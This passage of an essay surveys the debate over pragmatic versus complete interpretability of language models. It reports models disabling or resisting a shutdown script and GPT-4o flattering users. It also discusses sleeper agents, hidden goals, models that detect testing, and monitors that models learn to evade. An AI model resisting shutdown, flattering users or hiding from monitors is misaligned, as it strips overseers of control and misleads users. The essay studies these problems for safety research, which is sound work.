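Sometimes a much simpler method is enough. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that its computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown had priority. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown did, the model always complied. (Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even then, so this explanation may not hold for every model.)

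Nanda's team thinks a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. In its view, interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the structure and has made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to leave the tail unexplained if researchers can safely ignore it or limit its effects. It doesn't claim that complete explanation is impossible, and it wants some researchers to keep pursuing one.

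### Gao's case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not for his team. He compares understanding a network's mechanisms to using a debugger. A programmer can look for an error by printing a few values, guessing what went wrong, and printing some more, but each attempt reveals little and may mislead. A debugger shows what the program is doing as it runs, so the programmer often notices at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, for example when researchers want to know whether a well-behaved model is secretly pursuing other goals.

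Comparing interpretability to a debugger is somewhat generous to interpretability. A debugger shows a program's state in terms that a person chose, such as variables called "price" and "quantity". The equivalent for a network is its activations, which researchers can already read, but the difficult part is finding out what they stand for.

Gao's other main reason is that powerful future systems will probably be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working than someone who found it by trial and error. This is a fair criticism of the Sonnet 4.5 result, because one successful steering vector doesn't show that a similar vector would work on a very different model.

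Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of complete understanding, but thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. For instance, they can describe when a feature should be active, replace its real activations with ones predicted from the description, and check whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so he suggests starting with weaker tests and moving to stricter ones as the methods improve.

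As evidence of progress, he compares the circuit for Mary and John, with its two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, to circuits in OpenAI's sparse models, which explain roughly similar behaviours with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that his team had to train new models to get these smaller circuits, and that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. He hopes researchers can next produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

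A critic replying to Gao's essay argued that no person could fully understand a large model. If full understanding means being able to answer any question about the model, one person cannot hold that much detail. If it means being able to look up the relevant details for each question, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer, which again requires knowing the whole model. And if good but inconclusive reasons are enough, the critic saw little difference between seeking full understanding and the pragmatic goal. A theory in the form of a reference library has the same problem.

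Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether each kind of input might have its own explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. Researchers could then explain any particular summary without having a theory of summarising. This would be enough for many practical purposes, but the ambitious programme would have failed. Gao accepts that full understanding may not be possible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

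### Is it a mistake to look for mechanisms?

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic than Nanda's team in their May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers. They compare language models to the weather, living things and minds, which are all complex systems with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of neurons. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because the choice depended on too many small influences. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore recommend that researchers work from the top down, looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns.

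They also think the field's record is poor. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer, but one method gave nearly the same highlights after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that carried out one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

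The Chinchilla result is evidence that mechanisms are hard to find, but the saliency maps are less relevant because they show which parts of the input matter without describing a mechanism. The weather is also a questionable example, because forecasters ignore individual molecules but use equations for how air and heat move, which describe a mechanism at a larger scale. A system can be too complicated to explain neuron by neuron and still have mechanisms that people can understand.

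In August 2025, Potts replied to sceptics that networks are closed systems that people built. This point is less helpful than it sounds, because developers design the training process but not what the network learns. Any information a model has about budgets and mayors came from text that nobody wrote to train it.

Potts's argument from history is better. Researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022, so a disappointing decade is weak evidence that a field has no future. He also disputes Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns from interpretability are "roughly nonexistent", citing several improvements that came from it, including a record-setting image classifier that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found in 2013 with a new method for looking inside networks.

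Potts concedes much more on safety. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of circuits or activations played no part. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become less reliable.

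The tests of Sonnet 4.5 later that year come close to the success story Potts was missing, because behavioural tests had become unreliable and access to the model's activations helped. But Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector rather than a circuit, so this is better evidence for the pragmatic programme than for the ambitious one.

### When the rare cases are the dangerous ones

Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more serious objection to incomplete theories, that a short explanation of a model will leave out unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks are often in these cases. People looking for explanations tend to look for general patterns, so they are likely to overlook exceptions.

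Suppose a clinic uses a model to summarise a million letters from patients. Researchers have a short theory that the model keeps the main complaint and anything about drugs, and drops the rest. The theory correctly predicts 99% of the summaries. But in 1,000 of the letters, the patient mentions a dangerous drug allergy in passing, and the model leaves it out. The theory is wrong about 10,000 letters, including all 1,000 of these.

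Making the theory more accurate might not help. If the researchers corrected the other 9,000 errors, the theory would be right for 99.9% of the letters and still wrong for every dangerous one. A theory that was right for only 60% of the letters would be safer to rely on if it was always right about allergies.

Random checks are a slow way to find the problem. A sample of 100 letters has less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous one, and the researchers would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. An incomplete theory can speed up the search, because a computer could compare each summary with the theory's prediction and set aside the mismatches. One mismatch in ten involves an allergy, so the researchers would have a 95% chance of finding an allergy case after reading 29 mismatches. The theory is useful here because it makes definite predictions that turn out to be false.

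This still depends on having the right test letters. If the clinic tries the model only on letters about sore throats, nobody will find the problem. The 0.1% figure also holds only if patients write as they normally do. If someone wants to misuse a system, a rare failure can become common, because the attacker can choose the input that causes it every time.

The rare-case objection applies equally to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, so it is not a reason to choose high-level descriptions over mechanisms. A pattern of activity that corresponds to honesty also summarises many cases and may fit some of them badly. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors made from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. The objection better supports the ambitious programme, whose supporters think that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures.

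### Explaining only the property that matters

A pragmatic researcher could reply that protecting the clinic's patients requires only a theory of whether the summary mentions every allergy in the letter. Such a theory could account for this property in every case even if it left the rest of the summary unexplained.

Some experiments support this reply. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears and then to behave badly. Ordinary tests can miss the bad behaviour, but Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers detected it from the models' activations without needing a complete explanation of the models.

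Showing that a model has no such behaviour is harder. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Suppose the researchers initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had such a circuit. If it was equally likely to be anywhere and they would recognise it on sight, finding nothing should lower that probability only to about 7%. To bring it below 1%, they would have to examine about 91% of the model. Even these estimates are optimistic, because features that look harmless individually can contribute to deception.

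A partial theory can therefore reveal a danger more easily than it can rule one out. In the circuit for Mary and John, for example, when researchers removed the heads that normally performed the task, other heads performed it instead. Someone who had explained only the usual heads would have wrongly predicted that removing them would stop the behaviour.

People can sometimes protect the property without any theory of the model. The clinic could use a simple program that searches each letter for words such as "allergic" and copies any sentence containing them into the summary. People could understand this program completely, though it would miss a patient who wrote "penicillin nearly killed me". Filters have this weakness too. According to Barez and colleagues, simple ones are cheap but brittle, while more sophisticated ones are usually more robust but cost more to run.

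### Combining imperfect checks

No single check has to catch every failure. Suppose the search program misses 10% of the allergies that the summariser leaves out. A second language model, which compares each letter with its summary, misses 20%, and a monitor that reads the summariser's activations misses 30%. If these failures are independent, the proportion that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006,

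or six of the 1,000 dangerous letters. But the failures may not be independent. If every letter that defeats the search program also defeats the other two checks, 100 letters will get through. This might happen if the letters that are hardest for one check, such as those written in slang, are hard for all of them.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend combining different kinds of checks and designing systems to respond cautiously when a check fails. It is sensible to combine behavioural tests with monitors inside the model, because a model that can detect when it is being tested could pass every behavioural test.

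Using a monitor can also make it less reliable. In the discussion of Gao's essay, one supporter argued that this limits what pragmatic methods can achieve. When developers choose or train models to satisfy a monitor, they may favour models that hide whatever the monitor detects. The supporter hoped that deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing the signal. Another reader feared that a capable AI might encrypt its thoughts.

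Barez and colleagues also rate the ambitious approach as more robust to deception than the pragmatic one. This is a judgement, because nobody has a complete explanation of a large model to test. They warn that stronger interpretability methods could lead models to become harder to inspect, in an arms race with no clear end.

### Does usefulness crowd out understanding?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its research partly by what people can do with the results. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide decisions outside interpretability, such as which training data to remove or when a doctor should overrule the model's diagnosis. Research is more actionable if it specifies the action precisely and there is good evidence that the action works. They want researchers to compare each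 method with ordinary alternatives such as prompting, and to check that it changes the intended behaviour without making the model worse at other things.

They think researchers currently have little incentive to do this. Reviewers can accept a paper for a new method without evidence that the method is useful, and they may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

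Others worry that this standard will discourage research whose value isn't yet clear. The interpretability researcher David Bau defended curiosity-driven work in December 2025, arguing that nobody knows which techniques will lead to something useful. One critic of DeepMind's change similarly argued that before Newton and Darwin had worked out their theories, they could hardly have predicted how those theories would change the world.

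Some of Orgad and colleagues' own examples support Bau, because reviewers who insisted on an immediate use might have rejected research that later proved useful. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's multilayer perceptrons work like a memory in which patterns in the text retrieve stored information. They didn't recommend any particular action, but their study helped inspire later methods for editing facts in models. The discovery of induction heads, which let a transformer continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

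These examples don't show how often curiosity-driven research produces useful results, because people forget the studies that produced none. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but thinks the field already does plenty of it because researchers enjoy it. The team suggests exploring freely for a limited time, such as two weeks, and then looking for a task that the new insight helps with.

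A practical task can also test understanding. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams had to discover it. A team that succeeds has learned something about the model, so usefulness and understanding don't conflict in this case.

The conflict is greater when the task is a poor substitute for the real problem. A lie detector might do well on models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning, and fail on models that deceive without writing it down. Researchers who only tried to improve its score would learn little about deception. Comparing every new method with prompting, which works well on today's models, could also undervalue methods that might become valuable only when prompting stops working. Orgad and colleagues partly avoid this problem, since they don't ask every study to have an immediate use.

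### Governing AI when explanations are incomplete

Suzuki and Wang advise institutions to design rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Their theorem justifies "always" only if language is as complex as they suppose. But the advice is reasonable even without the theorem, because people already use large language models that nobody has completely explained.

If a government required a complete explanation of a model before anyone could use it, it would in effect ban language models. Barez and colleagues think such a requirement would delay benefits, as well as the experience of real use that helps safety research. They would generally let developers release a system that meets carefully defined thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

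If a government accepted any explanation that was right 99% of the time, the clinic's model would pass. A better rule might require developers to state how much of a model they examined and to word their conclusions accordingly. "We found no circuit for deception among the components with the largest effects" is a much weaker claim than "the model has no circuit for deception", and a regulator needs to know which one the evidence supports. Researchers don't have a good way to measure how much of a model they have covered, though, and the 30% in Barez and colleagues' example is hypothetical.

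Suzuki and Wang also suggest explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Someone has to choose those parts in advance, and the clinic might not think of allergies until a patient had been harmed. Developers would therefore have to keep checking the model after release, as Barez and colleagues recommend, and revise their view of what matters.

Different legal duties require different amounts of understanding. Without a complete theory of its model, a bank might still be able to explain why the model refused one loan by showing that a higher income would have changed the decision. The bank would need to understand far more to guarantee that the model never discriminates. Orgad and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires explanations for high-risk systems. They consider using interpretability to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism a largely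 unsolved problem, even when the model's parameters are public.

### What the camps still disagree about in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six approaches that researchers can combine. They expect pragmatic work to have an effect sooner and to be easier to apply to large models, while the results of ambitious work still come mainly from small, controlled settings. They also think sparse models blur the distinction, because developers make a practical change to how they build networks in order to understand them fully.

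The people involved often agree about what to do next. Nanda's team wants complete reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among many. Even the critic who told Gao that full understanding was unattainable liked most of the research he described. Orgad and colleagues say that many in the field are moving towards practical uses. Hendrycks and Hiscott differ more from the others, since they would spend less on the search for mechanisms and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

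Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Gao expects powerful future systems to be very different from today's, while Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous ones to be fairly similar. Nobody knows whether findings from small sparse models will apply to large ones, or whether dangerous behaviour usually comes from a network's legible structure or from its messy heuristics. Experiments could help with some of these questions, for instance by training models to satisfy a monitor and measuring how quickly the monitor stops working.

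Other disagreements are about priorities. Suppose everyone agreed that a group of researchers could choose between a 5% chance of fully explaining large models within ten years and an 80% chance of producing several useful monitors in the same time. Someone who thinks only full understanding could prevent a catastrophe might still try for the full explanation, while someone who mainly wants to make today's products safer would choose the monitors. People also want different things from interpretability. Nanda's team cares most about making powerful AI safe, whereas Potts also values what the research could contribute to linguistics and cognitive science.

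How much time researchers have affects both kinds of disagreement. One supporter of Gao argued that a line of research is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work. Nanda's team thinks powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, which favours methods that already work. But the supporter also thought researchers might be able to automate much of the work. If so, it might take far less than ten years, and even someone who expected powerful AI soon would have more reason to aim for complete understanding.
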